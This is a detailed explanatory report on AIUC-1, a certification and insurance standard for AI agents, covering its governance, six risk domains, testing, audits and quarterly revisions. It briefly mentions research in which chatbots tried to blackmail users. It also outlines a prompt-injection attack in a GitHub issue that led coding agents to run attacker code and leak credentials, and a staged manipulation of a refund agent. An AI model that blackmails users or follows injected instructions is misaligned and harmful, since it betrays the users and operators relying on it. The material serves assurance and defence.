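# AIUC-1: a certification standard for AI agents

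## What AIUC-1 is and who writes it

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that choose steps and use tools to pursue a goal rather than only answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, has published it since July 2025. The standard lists requirements in six risk domains (data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society). A vendor whose agent meets them can obtain a certificate and, through AIUC, liability insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC calls it a "standard" on its own authority, without the backing of an outside accreditation body. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality, calls it an attempt at a standard and warns that a single small company drives it.

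### The buyer's problem

Suppose a retailer wants a vendor's AI agent to handle customer support and issue refunds. The vendor's demonstration shows how the agent handles ordinary complaints. The retailer still doesn't know whether the agent will grant an undeserved refund if a customer tries two hundred phrasings, follow an attacker's instructions in text a customer pastes in (a prompt injection), or invent a policy when asked about one it doesn't know.

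That last case has already reached a court. The newsletter Why You Should Join recounts how an Air Canada chatbot told a bereaved traveller that he could buy full-price tickets and then apply to get more than half the cost back. No such application existed, and a small claims court ordered the airline to pay. Unlike that chatbot, which could only talk, an agent with a refund tool acts on its mistake immediately.

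The cost of such failures is uncertain. In a post for the network company Cisco, Chang, Anderson and colleagues cite a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 64 percent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. That figure covers all kinds of AI, not just agents, and two of the post's four writers are AIUC founders, who sell a remedy for such failures.

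Large buyers investigate each vendor themselves. An AI support start-up selling to them faces custom tests, attacks by hired testers, legal reviews and internal security sign-offs, according to Why You Should Join, which promotes AIUC to job seekers. The next customer then repeats the process. The audit firm Schellman notes that an agent's behaviour can change with its context, the tools it can use and the replies it gets from other systems, so a one-off assessment soon goes out of date.

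### "SOC 2 for AI agents"

Buyers of cloud software had a similar difficulty, and SOC 2 eased it. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses whether a service company's security controls worked over a stated period, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company can then give the same report to every customer who asks. The report's value depends on the accountant's independence. The Journal of Accountancy says that objectivity and independence guide all the profession's engagements and that a licensing regime enforces them. Why You Should Join puts the price of a report at $20,000 to $60,000, often every year. VentureBeat explains that vendors pay because large companies typically require SOC 2 before they share sensitive data.

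A clean SOC 2 report doesn't answer the retailer's question, because it covers the company, not the agent's behaviour. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told VentureBeat that SOC 2 contains nothing on AI, and that a buyer would now want to know what the vendor does with training data, how it deals with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and how it controls the agent's use of tools. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, notes that SOC 2 covers keeping customers' data separate in the infrastructure, but not whether an agent that serves several customers mixes their data in its reasoning. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, finds the same gap in ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, because a company can manage its AI well and still not know whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

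Kvist has called AIUC-1 "a SOC 2 for AI agents" since the launch, and Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud, has called for such a standard in the same words. The comparison fits the purpose of the two schemes, since both have requirements detailed enough for a third party to check and produce a report that many buyers can reuse. It fits their form less well. SOC 2 produces an accountant's report under criteria set by a professional body, the AICPA, whereas AIUC-1 produces a certificate from the company that wrote the criteria. AIUC-1 also tests the product by attacking it. In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

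### The launch and the founders' case

AIUC launched publicly on 23 July 2025 with $15 million in seed money. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, led the round through his firm NFDG. The other investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The consultant Mark Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, says AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026, but not whether that includes the seed round.

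Insurance Journal (2025) names three co-founders. Kvist was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, previously founded a consumer underwriting business. Rajiv Dattani led insurance work as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and then became chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

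Kvist and Dattani propose giving someone a financial stake in the agent's good behaviour, because they think neither voluntary commitments nor regulation will work alone. Kvist told Goldman that AI companies were already walking back their voluntary safety commitments, and that top-down regulation is "hard to get right". He gave VentureBeat the example of the EU AI Act, which was begun in 2021 and was still subject to delay four years later.

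Dattani explained how the standard, audits and insurance fit together in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC's seed round. An insurer that covers an agent's failures needs to tell good risks from bad, so it needs a written list of good practices, which is the standard. Vendors would readily say they meet it, so someone else has to audit them. The insurer can then charge less for an agent that passes, which gives the vendor a financial reason to comply. Dattani expects the insurer's interests to keep the standard reasonable, because nobody buys a policy if the requirements are too heavy, and the insurer pays the claims if they are too light.

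The founders base this on history. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives as its first example Philadelphia in 1752, where Benjamin Franklin's mutual fire insurer encouraged brick construction and better fire-fighting. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products, and in 1959 they set up an institute for highway safety, nearly a decade before federal action. These examples are all successes, and the people who chose them had a company to build. They also all involve hazards that insurers could count, because houses burned and cars crashed in large numbers.

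AI agents have no such record, and the argument depends on whether insurers can price them anyway. Dattani conceded in the interview that insurers lack loss data and that historical figures would describe AI from before large language models. He proposes red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the agent, and using the rate and severity of the failures they provoke in place of past claims. Kvist acknowledged that nobody knows how the largest losses are distributed, and pointed to American nuclear power, where operators must insure themselves and the government takes over above a cap. Forecasts of the market show how unsettled the pricing is. Kvist predicted to Goldman that insurance for AI agents would be worth $500 billion by 2030, while an estimate quoted by Why You Should Join puts AI liability premiums at $4.7 billion a year by 2032.

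### Who does what

At the launch, AIUC presented the audits as its own work. In February 2026, Schellman (2026) announced that it had become the first outside firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1. According to the announcement, AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the detailed report.

| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| AIUC | Writes and revises the standard, accredits auditors, runs the technical evaluations, issues certificates, arranges insurance |
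| Accredited auditors | Collect and examine evidence on the vendor's controls, write the report |
| Insurers | Carry the policies and pay the claims |
| Vendor | Puts an agent forward, supplies the evidence, pays for certification |
| Contributors and consortium | Advise on the text |

In the interview, Dattani said AIUC intends to be a managing general agent, an intermediary that designs and sells policies for established insurers and is paid according to how the policies perform. AIUC does not carry the insured risk on its own balance sheet.

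In the last step, a bank considering a support agent asks the vendor for its AIUC-1 report, reads which safeguards the vendor has in place and how the agent performed under attack, and decides whether to use it. Kvist said explicitly that this decision is the buyer's, since a hospital and a retailer can reasonably accept different risks.

### Contributors, partners and the consortium

AIUC attaches three labels to the outsiders who help with the text, and the labels overlap. Technical contributors are specialists who supply research, attack catalogues or drafting advice. The security firm Open Cybersecurity, which offers a guide to the standard for Latin America, gives the fullest list of names on its page *AIUC-1*. Among them are:

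- Hyrum Anderson of Cisco
- Sanmi Koyejo, who leads research on trustworthy AI at Stanford
- Christina Liaghati of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, where she leads ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems
- Jason Clinton, deputy security chief of Anthropic
- Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud
- Aparna Chennapragada of Microsoft

The page lists contributors and consortium members under one heading, so readers cannot tell from it which role a person has. Other sources confirm part of the list. Anderson co-signed Cisco's announcement, but as director rather than senior director, the title on the list. The announcement also names MITRE and Koyejo's laboratory as fellow contributors. Dattani confirmed in the interview that Anthropic's deputy security chief takes part, but he was describing the consortium. The source for Chennapragada's name is the third-party list.

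Cisco, one of the contributors, has a framework that classifies attacks on AI, and AIUC links the framework's entries to AIUC-1's requirements. Chang and colleagues, for example, match direct prompt injection to requirements B001 (third-party testing), B002 (detecting hostile input) and B005 (filtering input in real time). The automation company UiPath joined as a founding technical contributor in November 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *UiPath Becomes Founding Contributor to AIUC-1 Security Standard* (2025).

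In its 2026 company descriptions, AIUC says it developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE. At the launch, VentureBeat gave a different list: the accounting firm PwC, Orrick, and academics from Stanford and MIT. The partners' work varies. John Bautista, a partner at Orrick, helped create the standard, and in Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025) he introduces AIUC as one of the firm's new clients. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* matches its own AI controls to those of AIUC-1 and was open to outside comments until 28 December 2025. Since June 2026 it has also let certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of providers. In announcing the mark, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists itself, Orrick and MITRE among the technical contributors, so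 "partner" does not refer to a separate body with separate powers.

The consortium is the largest group and the one AIUC mentions most. Its members are security and risk leaders from companies that buy or deploy agents. When Dattani described it in late 2025, it had only just started, and he named JPMorgan Chase and the data company Confluent among the employers represented. In February 2026, Schellman said it had more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. By August, KPMG (2026) reported more than 250 leaders from the Fortune 1000, so part of the growth came from including a wider pool of companies. Neither figure shows how many members take an active part.

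### Who decides on the text

Before the first version, AIUC's founders asked more than 500 people at companies deploying AI what worried them, including security leaders and general counsel in banking and health. Dattani said that for later versions, AIUC seeks advice every quarter. Companies with agents in certification report which safeguards work for them, academics and makers of safety tools share new research, and consortium members describe the risks they see in their own deployments. AIUC asks all of them what is missing, where the technology is heading and how to word a requirement to capture its purpose.

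In Dattani's words, these people "give us input". AIUC, whose standards lead is Emil Bender Lassen, then decides the text. Neither founder mentioned a vote or a veto for contributors. Kvist said that most topics caused little dispute, partly because under much of the standard, vendors disclose what they do and buyers decide what level is acceptable. The exception was harm to society at large. Some companies saw little reason to pay for checks on whether a product could help someone mount large cyberattacks, since that danger hardly affects the individual buyer. AIUC included the checks anyway. Kvist called this one of its "judgment calls" and said the reason was that a single disaster could set back the whole industry.

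Consortium members advise on AIUC-1 but have no veto, so membership does not mean that they endorse all of it. Resilient Cyber, whose author joined the consortium, praises the standard warmly but describes its safety domain as "incredibly opaque and subjective" and considers the society domain one of the more aspirational parts. Membership is also distinct from certification. KPMG announced that one of its products, the agent platform aIQ Capture, had passed the tests and received a certificate, and that the firm would also join the consortium. A vendor that advertises itself as a contributor or member is saying that someone on its staff advises AIUC, but to show that its agent has passed, it needs a certificate that names the agent.

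## What the six domains require and how they are revised

### Domains, requirements and controls

AIUC-1 has six risk domains, lettered A to F. Each domain contains numbered requirements for the vendor. Each requirement has controls, which are the specific measures for which an auditor collects evidence.

Requirement A001 says that a vendor has to set out how it uses customers' input data to train and run models, how long it keeps the data, and what rights customers have over it. *Establish input data policy*, a page on the compliance reference site myctrl.tools, lists three controls for this requirement. A001.1 is the policy itself, which vendors normally prove with terms of service or a data processing agreement. A001.2 is the technical enforcement of the policy, which a vendor might prove with a screenshot of a scheduled job that deletes expired records. A001.3 is a written process for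 people who ask to see, move or delete their data. The first two are "core" controls, which a vendor should have, and the third is "supplemental", which means it is optional. A privacy policy alone therefore doesn't meet A001, because it doesn't show that the vendor actually deletes expired data.

Requirements are either mandatory or optional, and their controls are separately labeled core or supplemental. For example, A001 is mandatory, while B005, on filtering hostile input, is optional but still has a core control. That control applies only to vendors that adopt B005.

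Which requirements apply also depends on the type of agent. A001 is "universal", so it applies to every agent. B005 applies to agents that generate text, voice or images. D004, on testing an agent's tool calls (its use of outside software), is mandatory for agents with what AIUC-1 calls the "automation" capability. It would apply to a support agent that issues refunds, but not to a chatbot that can only talk. Each requirement also has a set frequency, which is every 12 months for A001 and B005 and every three months for D004.

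By mid-2026 AIUC-1 had 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements in the January version, and AIUC added two more, A008 and B010, in July. The January list skips the numbers E007 and E014, so anyone who overlooks the gaps would also count 51 requirements in that version. The 51 in the title of Adversis' unofficial reference, *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, could therefore refer to either list.

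Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Lenny Zeltser's "50+ controls" and LatticeFlow AI's 49 controls are what AIUC-1 calls requirements. The 64 rules in Aguardic's *The AI Agent Security Standard. Now Enforceable as Code* are the company's own software checks for the same 49 requirements.

### Domain A: data and privacy

Domain A covers data that reaches someone who shouldn't have it, or that the vendor uses in ways the customer never agreed to. All seven requirements the domain had before July are mandatory, according to Aguardic, which sells compliance software.

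A003 limits the agent to information relevant to its task and the user's role. A support agent looking up one shopper's order should not be able to open the whole customer database. A005 covers cases where an agent serving two customers exposes one's data to the other, the gap Resilient Cyber found in SOC 2. A006 covers leaks of personal information in the agent's answers, and A007 covers answers that reproduce someone else's copyrighted work.

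A published policy is enough to meet A002, which covers who owns the agent's output and how customers can have it deleted. A003 to A007 require safeguards in the product, so the vendor has to show permission settings, filters or logs.

### A008: a leaked credential, from failure to proof

A coding agent usually works with credentials, the keys and tokens that let it log in to a code repository or a paid AI model. Anyone who copies a key can use it until its owner cancels it. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes how researchers attacked three such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Each vendor was running its agent in its own repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub.

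In the attack on Claude Code, the researchers put a prompt injection in a GitHub issue, a post where users report bugs. The injection made the agent's machine run the attacker's code. An attacker could then read arbitrary files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's service. Anthropic issued several patches. The three vendors shipped similar default settings, so companies that used these agents in automated workflows could have had the same weakness without making any mistake.

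Several requirements in the January text cover parts of this chain. B002 calls for detecting hostile input, and D003 for limiting what tool calls can do. A004 calls for protecting confidential information, which might include a key, from leaking through the model's outputs or interactions. But in this attack, code that the agent ran could take the key without the agent printing it in an answer, so a vendor could have satisfied A004 with a filter on the agent's replies and still lost its keys. None of the 49 requirements in that text mentions credentials. A008 makes preventing credential leaks a separate requirement.

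For A001.2, a neighbouring requirement, auditors accept a screenshot of a working configuration. For a control such as A008.1, they would probably accept settings which show that the keys sit in a vault separate from the files the agent can read, and that the agent receives only a short-lived token with few permissions. Logs would show whether the vendor catches a key on its way out, provided that the logs don't themselves store the key.

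Neither of these proves that the attack fails. A tester could check by planting a decoy key in the agent's working environment, opening an issue with hidden instructions to fetch it, and recording whether the decoy leaves that environment. A useful report would include the agent's version, the phrasings tried, the result, and how long the vendor took to fix any attack that succeeded. A written rule that developers must not share keys would prove very little, since no developer shared one in the Claude Code attack.

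### Domain B: security

Domain B covers attackers who manipulate the agent or break into the systems around it. It had nine requirements in January. Under B001, a qualified third party attacks the agent with hostile inputs, following a recognised catalogue of attacks. B006 restricts the agent to actions that fit its stated purpose. B004 addresses outsiders who probe or copy the agent through its public interface, and B008 protects the environment in which the model runs.

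myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering* lists five controls for B005, the optional requirement on input filtering. The only core control, B005.1, calls for an automated filter that checks inputs before they reach the model, and a screenshot of the filter's settings and thresholds is normally enough evidence. The supplemental controls cover the reasons for the thresholds, the message a user sees when the filter blocks something, the logs of flagged inputs, and a periodic report on how often the filter is wrong. Only the report, B005.5, measures whether the filter works. Because B005.5 is supplemental, a vendor can meet B005 with a filter whose error rate it has never checked, and a buyer has to look to the B001 test for evidence that attacks fail. Because B005 itself is optional, a certified vendor may have left out one of the three requirements that Cisco matched to direct prompt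 injection.

### Domain C: safety

Domain C covers answers that hurt or offend people, or that stray outside the agent's job. It had 12 requirements in January. It starts with C001, a taxonomy in which the vendor defines its agent's risks and grades their severity. According to myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy*, C001 is mandatory for every agent and due every three months. An internal policy document satisfies one of its two controls, and meeting notes or a change log from the quarterly reviews satisfy the other.

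C001 requires only a document, the vendor's taxonomy of risks, but much of the testing depends on it. Before release, the vendor tests the agent in-house against every category it has defined (C002). It then builds safeguards against the extra risks it has listed (C005) and monitors the agent in use across all the categories (C008). An outside tester tests for the extra risks every three months (C012). If the vendor of a banking agent leaves bad investment advice out of its taxonomy, C012 doesn't require the tester to look for it. The vendor has less discretion under C010, which lists what the outside tester must look for: distressed or angry responses, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception. For a buyer, the taxonomy is probably the most useful document to request in this domain, since it shows what the vendor thought worth testing.

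Some requirements in the domain cover what happens after a bad answer. C007 calls for a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, and C009 calls for ways for users to complain and staff to step in. A configured alert and a record of reviewed cases would be natural evidence for both.

### Domain D: reliability

Reliability has only four requirements in the January text. D001 requires safeguards against hallucinated answers, and D002 requires an outside test, at least every three months, of how often such answers still occur. D003 requires safeguards against unsafe tool calls, and D004 requires outside testing of tool calls on the same schedule. D001 and D002 cover errors like the invented refund policy in the Air Canada case, while D003 and D004 cover errors like an agent paying out an undeserved refund.

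The evidence for D004 is a report, which according to myctrl.tools must give the risks tested, the method, the findings, and how long the vendor took to fix the problems found. The vendor also keeps records of the assessors' qualifications and independence. The vendor's risk taxonomy determines what is tested, so the weakness of C001 also affects this domain. For the refund agent, a buyer would want that taxonomy to include refunds above the permitted limit and refunds to the wrong account.

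### Domain E: accountability

If nobody at the vendor is responsible for an agent's failures, small ones go unnoticed and large ones get a slow response. The Cloud Security Alliance page on the domains describes Domain E as covering defined ownership, formal approvals, failure plans and checks on suppliers. With 15 requirements in January, it is the largest domain, although Aguardic lists Safety, which has 12, as the largest.

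E001, E002 and E003 require written plans for a security or privacy breach, for a harmful output that seriously hurts a customer, and for a hallucination that costs a customer a substantial sum. Each plan must state who is responsible and when the vendor will bring in lawyers, public relations advisers and insurers. A customer might sue over any of these events, so an insurer would want a policyholder to have prepared for them. E004 requires a named person to be accountable for each significant change to the system. E006 covers due diligence on the companies that supply the underlying models, which matters because most vendors build their agents on other companies' models.

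Vendors can meet most of this domain's requirements with documents. Two exceptions are E015, which requires logs of what the agent did, and E016, which requires the vendor to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. An auditor can check both by using the agent and then reading the log. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Accountability Controls*, a set of automated rules, covers E015, E016 and the acceptable use policy in E010. The other 12 requirements are hard to check automatically from an agent's output, because somebody has to write the plan, hold the review or sign the approval.

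### Domain F: society

Domain F concerns harm to people other than the vendor and its customers. Its two requirements are F001, which covers the use of an agent to carry out cyberattacks, and F002, which covers its use for catastrophic harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to LatticeFlow AI, both require guardrails that the vendor has "implemented and documented".

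Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls* shows what such guardrails might look for. Its F001 rules detect malware in the agent's output and block help with planning an attack. Its F002 rules detect instructions for making weapons and flag research that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. The wording of F001 and F002 does not specify how many dangerous requests may get past the guardrails.

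### Which requirements need a test

The table sorts the 49 requirements of the January version by the evidence their wording calls for. The sorting is approximate because a requirement can have several kinds of controls, as A001 does.

| Domain | Outside test of the agent | Working safeguard or in-house test | Documents and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy (7) | None | A001, A003–A007 | A002 |
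| B. Security (9) | B001 | B002–B009 | None |
| C. Safety (12) | C010–C012 | C002–C009 | C001 |
| D. Reliability (4) | D002, D004 | D001, D003 | None |
| E. Accountability (15) | None | E009, E015, E016 | E001–E006, E008, E010–E013, E017 |
| F. Society (2) | None | F001, F002 | None |

Only six of the 49 requirements explicitly call for an outside test. Five of these tests must take place at least every three months, while the wording of the sixth, B001, sets no interval. Paperwork alone could satisfy about 14 other requirements. For the remaining 29, the vendor has to show that a safeguard exists, usually with a screenshot, a log or a demonstration, but no one independent has to try to defeat it.

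Domain A includes no outside tests, which is surprising because leaked customer data is among the first things buyers worry about. A tester under B001 may well try to extract such data, but buyers who care about this should check the report to confirm that the tester did.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind Safety and Society, which he describes as judgment-based areas "where documentation alone can satisfy the requirement". The January text only partly supports this for Safety. C001 requires only documents, but C010, C011 and C012 require a qualified third party to test the agent every quarter. His concern applies better to what the tests measure, because the vendor's own taxonomy determines the scope of C012, and testers must use judgment to decide whether an answer is "angry" or "deceptive".

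He is closer to right about Society. A vendor must have guardrails in place, so a policy alone should not pass, but a screenshot of a filter and a page describing it could be enough. D001 has a companion requirement for outside testing, D002, but F001 and F002 have none. The main changes of April and July concerned tool connections, agent identity and coding agents, so they probably did not change this difference. The difference is odd, given that AIUC insisted on these checks over some companies' objections.

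### The quarterly revision

AIUC revises the standard every quarter so that it "evolves as technology, risk, and regulation evolves", according to a statement quoted by arc42. The 2026 releases differ considerably in size and subject.

The January release clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). A voice agent can fail in ways that a text agent can't, for instance by imitating a real person's voice. ElevenLabs, a maker of synthetic voices, received the first certification for voice AI in 2026. It is also one of the standard's technical contributors, according to arc42.

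The 15 April release was much larger. CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* (2026) reports that AIUC updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls. Fourteen is more than a quarter of the January total. Most of the changes dealt with how agents connect to other systems, either through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method of linking agents to outside tools and data, or through the channels that agents from different companies use to communicate. Suppose the retailer's support agent reaches the payment system through an MCP server and takes instructions from a delivery company's agent. After April, reviewers pay more attention to whether the vendor approved that server, how it verifies the other agent's identity, whether it logs what the two agents do, and who monitors the outside parties.

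In July AIUC added A008 and B010, both aimed at coding agents, and published guidance on scoping and re-certification. It scheduled the next release for 15 October 2026.

The argument for revising the standard this often is that the failures change quickly. If AIUC had fixed the standard in January, it would still have no specific requirements on stolen credentials, and an auditor could have passed a coding agent without asking where it keeps its keys. Frequent revision also makes mistakes easier to correct, because AIUC can remove a requirement within months if it proves vague or useless. The gaps at E007 and E014 suggest that AIUC removes requirements as well as adding them.

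Because AIUC-1 is revised between audits, two certificates may not attest to the same thing. If one coding-agent vendor is certified against the January text and another against July's, both can truthfully advertise an AIUC-1 certificate, but the first vendor's auditor did not check A008, which was not in the January text. Full audits are annual, so as many as four releases can appear between one audit and the next. Quarterly retests of the agent narrow the gap for requirements that call for testing, but they do much less for a new requirement that rests on documents or configuration, which somebody has to collect and examine.

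A requirement's number doesn't identify its version, because AIUC can revise a requirement and keep its number, as it seems to have done with most of the 14 in the April release. A contract that requires a vendor to "comply with B006" therefore doesn't specify which quarter's version applies. Software built on the standard can also become outdated. A compliance tool that covers 49 requirements may have covered all of them in January but now lack A008 and B010.

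arc42 cites a proposed scale for the maturity of a company's agent security that takes the version into account. A completed AIUC-1 readiness assessment counts as evidence for level four, while level five calls for a certificate against the most recent quarterly text. That rewards vendors who keep up, although it also means that a vendor can drop a level without changing anything in its product. A buyer can avoid most of these difficulties by asking for the version and date of the text behind the certificate, and then checking which later requirements apply to the agent in question. For a coding agent certified before July, A008 and B010 are the obvious place to start.

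## How an agent is tested, audited and certified

Suppose the vendor of the retailer's refund agent wants a certificate. The agent works in web chat, looks up orders, refunds up to $200 on its own and passes larger claims to a human. The vendor would go through the steps described in *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026): scoping, a gap assessment, remediation, a technical evaluation and an audit, after which AIUC issues the certificate. Sigman, a manager at Schellman, says this takes most organisations four to eight weeks. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a certified maker of customer-service agents, says AIUC gives two estimates, four to eight weeks on one page and five to ten on another. The time depends mostly on how much the vendor has to fix.

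### Scoping

The vendor and its assessors first agree on what they will examine. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, they define the product, identify the people responsible for it, review its architecture and list the evidence the vendor must produce. A company with several agents usually starts with the riskiest, which Sigman takes to mean the one with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences of failure. The first update of 2026 added a scoping questionnaire on the agent's capabilities, according to *AIUC-1 — AI Agent Certification Standard*, a page on a third-party wiki. The requirements on tool calls apply to the refund agent because it can move money.

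In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser first objects that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. The vendor can therefore choose which product to submit, and which of its tools, data flows and deployments the certificate will cover. Fin's list of systems that may qualify includes summarisation and image generation, which many people wouldn't call agents. The refund vendor could certify a version that only looks up orders, then display the badge beside the version that issues refunds. A retailer who saw only "support agent" on the certificate couldn't tell which version had been certified.

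AIUC published guidance on scoping in July 2026. Such guidance can lead vendors to describe their agents in comparable terms, which makes it easier for buyers to check a certificate against the product on sale. It can't fully resolve Zeltser's concern, because certification is voluntary and vendors still choose what to submit.

### Gap assessment and remediation

Before signing a contract, AIUC compares the public evidence about a vendor with the standard and then goes through the requirements with the vendor one by one. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC can do this within 24 hours, and that the process gives both sides an estimate of the work and the price. He broadly agreed with the host's guess that prices start in five figures and reach six for large products. The vendor pays every year.

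The amount of work varies widely. Dattani said in the same interview that AIUC's largest customer, with thousands of employees, needed only a few hours from its security team. The smallest had two or three employees when it started, and AIUC had to help it build the safeguards.

Suppose the assessment shows that the refund agent's $200 limit exists only in its written instructions, so a persuasive customer might talk the agent past it. The vendor moves the limit into the payment software, which then rejects any larger refund the agent requests. The vendor also writes the missing plan for handling a costly hallucination. Sigman says that AIUC's team works with the vendor on both the technical fixes and the policies.

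This help is useful to a small vendor, but AIUC then tests safeguards it helped to design. If a filter it recommended fails, that reflects on AIUC's own advice. An outside auditor doesn't entirely remove the problem, since Sensiba also helps vendors find their gaps before it judges the evidence.

### The technical evaluation

AIUC then attacks the agent. Kvist said the tests start from a database of incidents. Some are real, like the Air Canada refund, and others come from research, such as experiments in which chatbots tried to blackmail their users. AIUC sorts the incidents by kind of harm and method of attack, then builds its tests from them. Mindgard, which sells testing software, says evaluations typically combine automated scenarios with human testers, who can manipulate an agent through a series of steps.

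A tester might tell the refund agent that a parcel never arrived, then claim to be a store manager, then paste in a forged email approving the refund. The useful results are the number of attempts, how many of them got a refund, and what the tester had to do to get one.

The vendor usually goes through several rounds of testing. Kvist said that up to 25 percent of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round, and that AIUC often sees those rates drop by 90 percent after the vendor adds safeguards. A 90 percent drop from 25 percent would still let one in every 40 attempts succeed. An attacker who can open a new chat after each failure could easily make that many attempts.

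It is also unclear what the improvement measures, because a vendor can learn to block a fixed set of attacks and remain open to slightly different ones. If the refund agent now rejects forged emails, the second round should include forged screenshots and invented order numbers, because repeating the emails would mostly confirm that the vendor had fixed that one weakness. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter, and that when to stop testing is a "judgment call", since enough effort will breach any system.

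According to Sensiba, a vendor whose agent fails at this stage repairs the weaknesses before certification. Neither Sensiba nor Sigman specifies a pass mark, so a buyer can't infer from the certificate alone that the agent failed fewer than, say, 1 percent of its tests.

### What a number of tests can prove

Announcements of certificates sometimes include the number of tests. KPMG reported more than 900 technical tests of aIQ Capture, covering hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety, prompt injection and other scenarios. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* mentions more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, but describes them as a feature of AIUC-1 certification in general, so the number for ElevenLabs' agents may be different.

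These figures can't be used to rank the two products, because a "test" and a "simulation" may be different units, and either can take many prompts. Sensiba says that an agent must undergo thousands of adversarial prompts before certification, which is consistent with KPMG's figure of 900 only if a test can contain several prompts.

Even a perfect score has limits, and it is possible to work out roughly what they are. KPMG published no pass rate, so what follows is an illustration and not an estimate for aIQ Capture. Suppose an agent passed all of 900 independent tests, drawn at random from the kind of requests it will meet in use. Let *p* be its chance of failing on one such request. The chance of 900 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^900, and the 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

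(1 − *p*)^900 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/900) ≈ 0.0033

So an agent with a perfect score could still fail in up to about 0.33 percent of similar cases, or 330 in 100,000. If it passes 5,000 tests without a failure, that upper bound falls to about 0.06 percent.

Both assumptions matter a lot. If the 900 tests were 90 phrasings each of ten attacks, and each attack either worked in every phrasing or failed in every phrasing, the tester would have only ten independent results. Ten passes out of ten give an upper bound of about 26 percent. This worry is plausible because Mindgard says the figure of 5,000 scenarios describes coverage across attack categories and includes many versions of the same attack.

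Test results are evidence only about cases similar to the ones tested. Nine hundred passes in English web chat are no evidence of how the agent will handle Spanish phone calls, or a refund tool that the vendor adds next month. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. If one phrasing in a thousand gets the refund agent to pay an undeserved $200, the person who finds it will use it again and may well post it online.

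### The audit

While AIUC tests the agent, an accredited auditor examines the rest of the evidence. Sensiba says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, as well as documents. For the refund agent, the auditor would want to see the $200 limit in the payment software and a log entry showing that the limit had stopped a larger refund. The auditor then writes the report and sends it to AIUC.

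Schellman is no longer the only authorised auditor. Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation. The certification company BSI also advertises an *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* service that combines adversarial testing with an audit. According to Fin, only AIUC can issue an official certificate, so a buyer who receives one through another firm should check that AIUC issued it and that the auditor was accredited at the time. AIUC accredits auditors itself, whereas firms that certify against ISO 42001 can get their accreditation from an outside body.

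Zeltser also objects to the vendor choosing its own auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, so one that rejects too many screenshots may lose next year's engagement to one that accepts them. He says promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2.

The division of work limits the damage somewhat, because AIUC runs the technical evaluation whichever auditor the vendor picks. The refund vendor can't get an easier set of attacks by changing firms. It might find a firm that reviews its documents and settings more leniently, though, and by the classification in the previous section, about 43 of the 49 requirements in the January text could depend on those. AIUC could discipline a lax auditor by withdrawing its accreditation, but AIUC also wants more vendors to certify.

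### The certificate and the retests

The vendor receives a certificate, a report with the evaluation results, and a badge for its website. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the certificate holders. More recently, BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

A certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if AIUC tests the agent at least every three months. If AIUC certifies the refund agent on 1 September 2026, retests are due by about 1 December, 1 March and 1 June. Kvist said AIUC retests on this schedule because vendors change their products and researchers keep finding new attacks. A vendor that replaces the underlying model on 2 December could still run the new one for almost three months before AIUC tests it.

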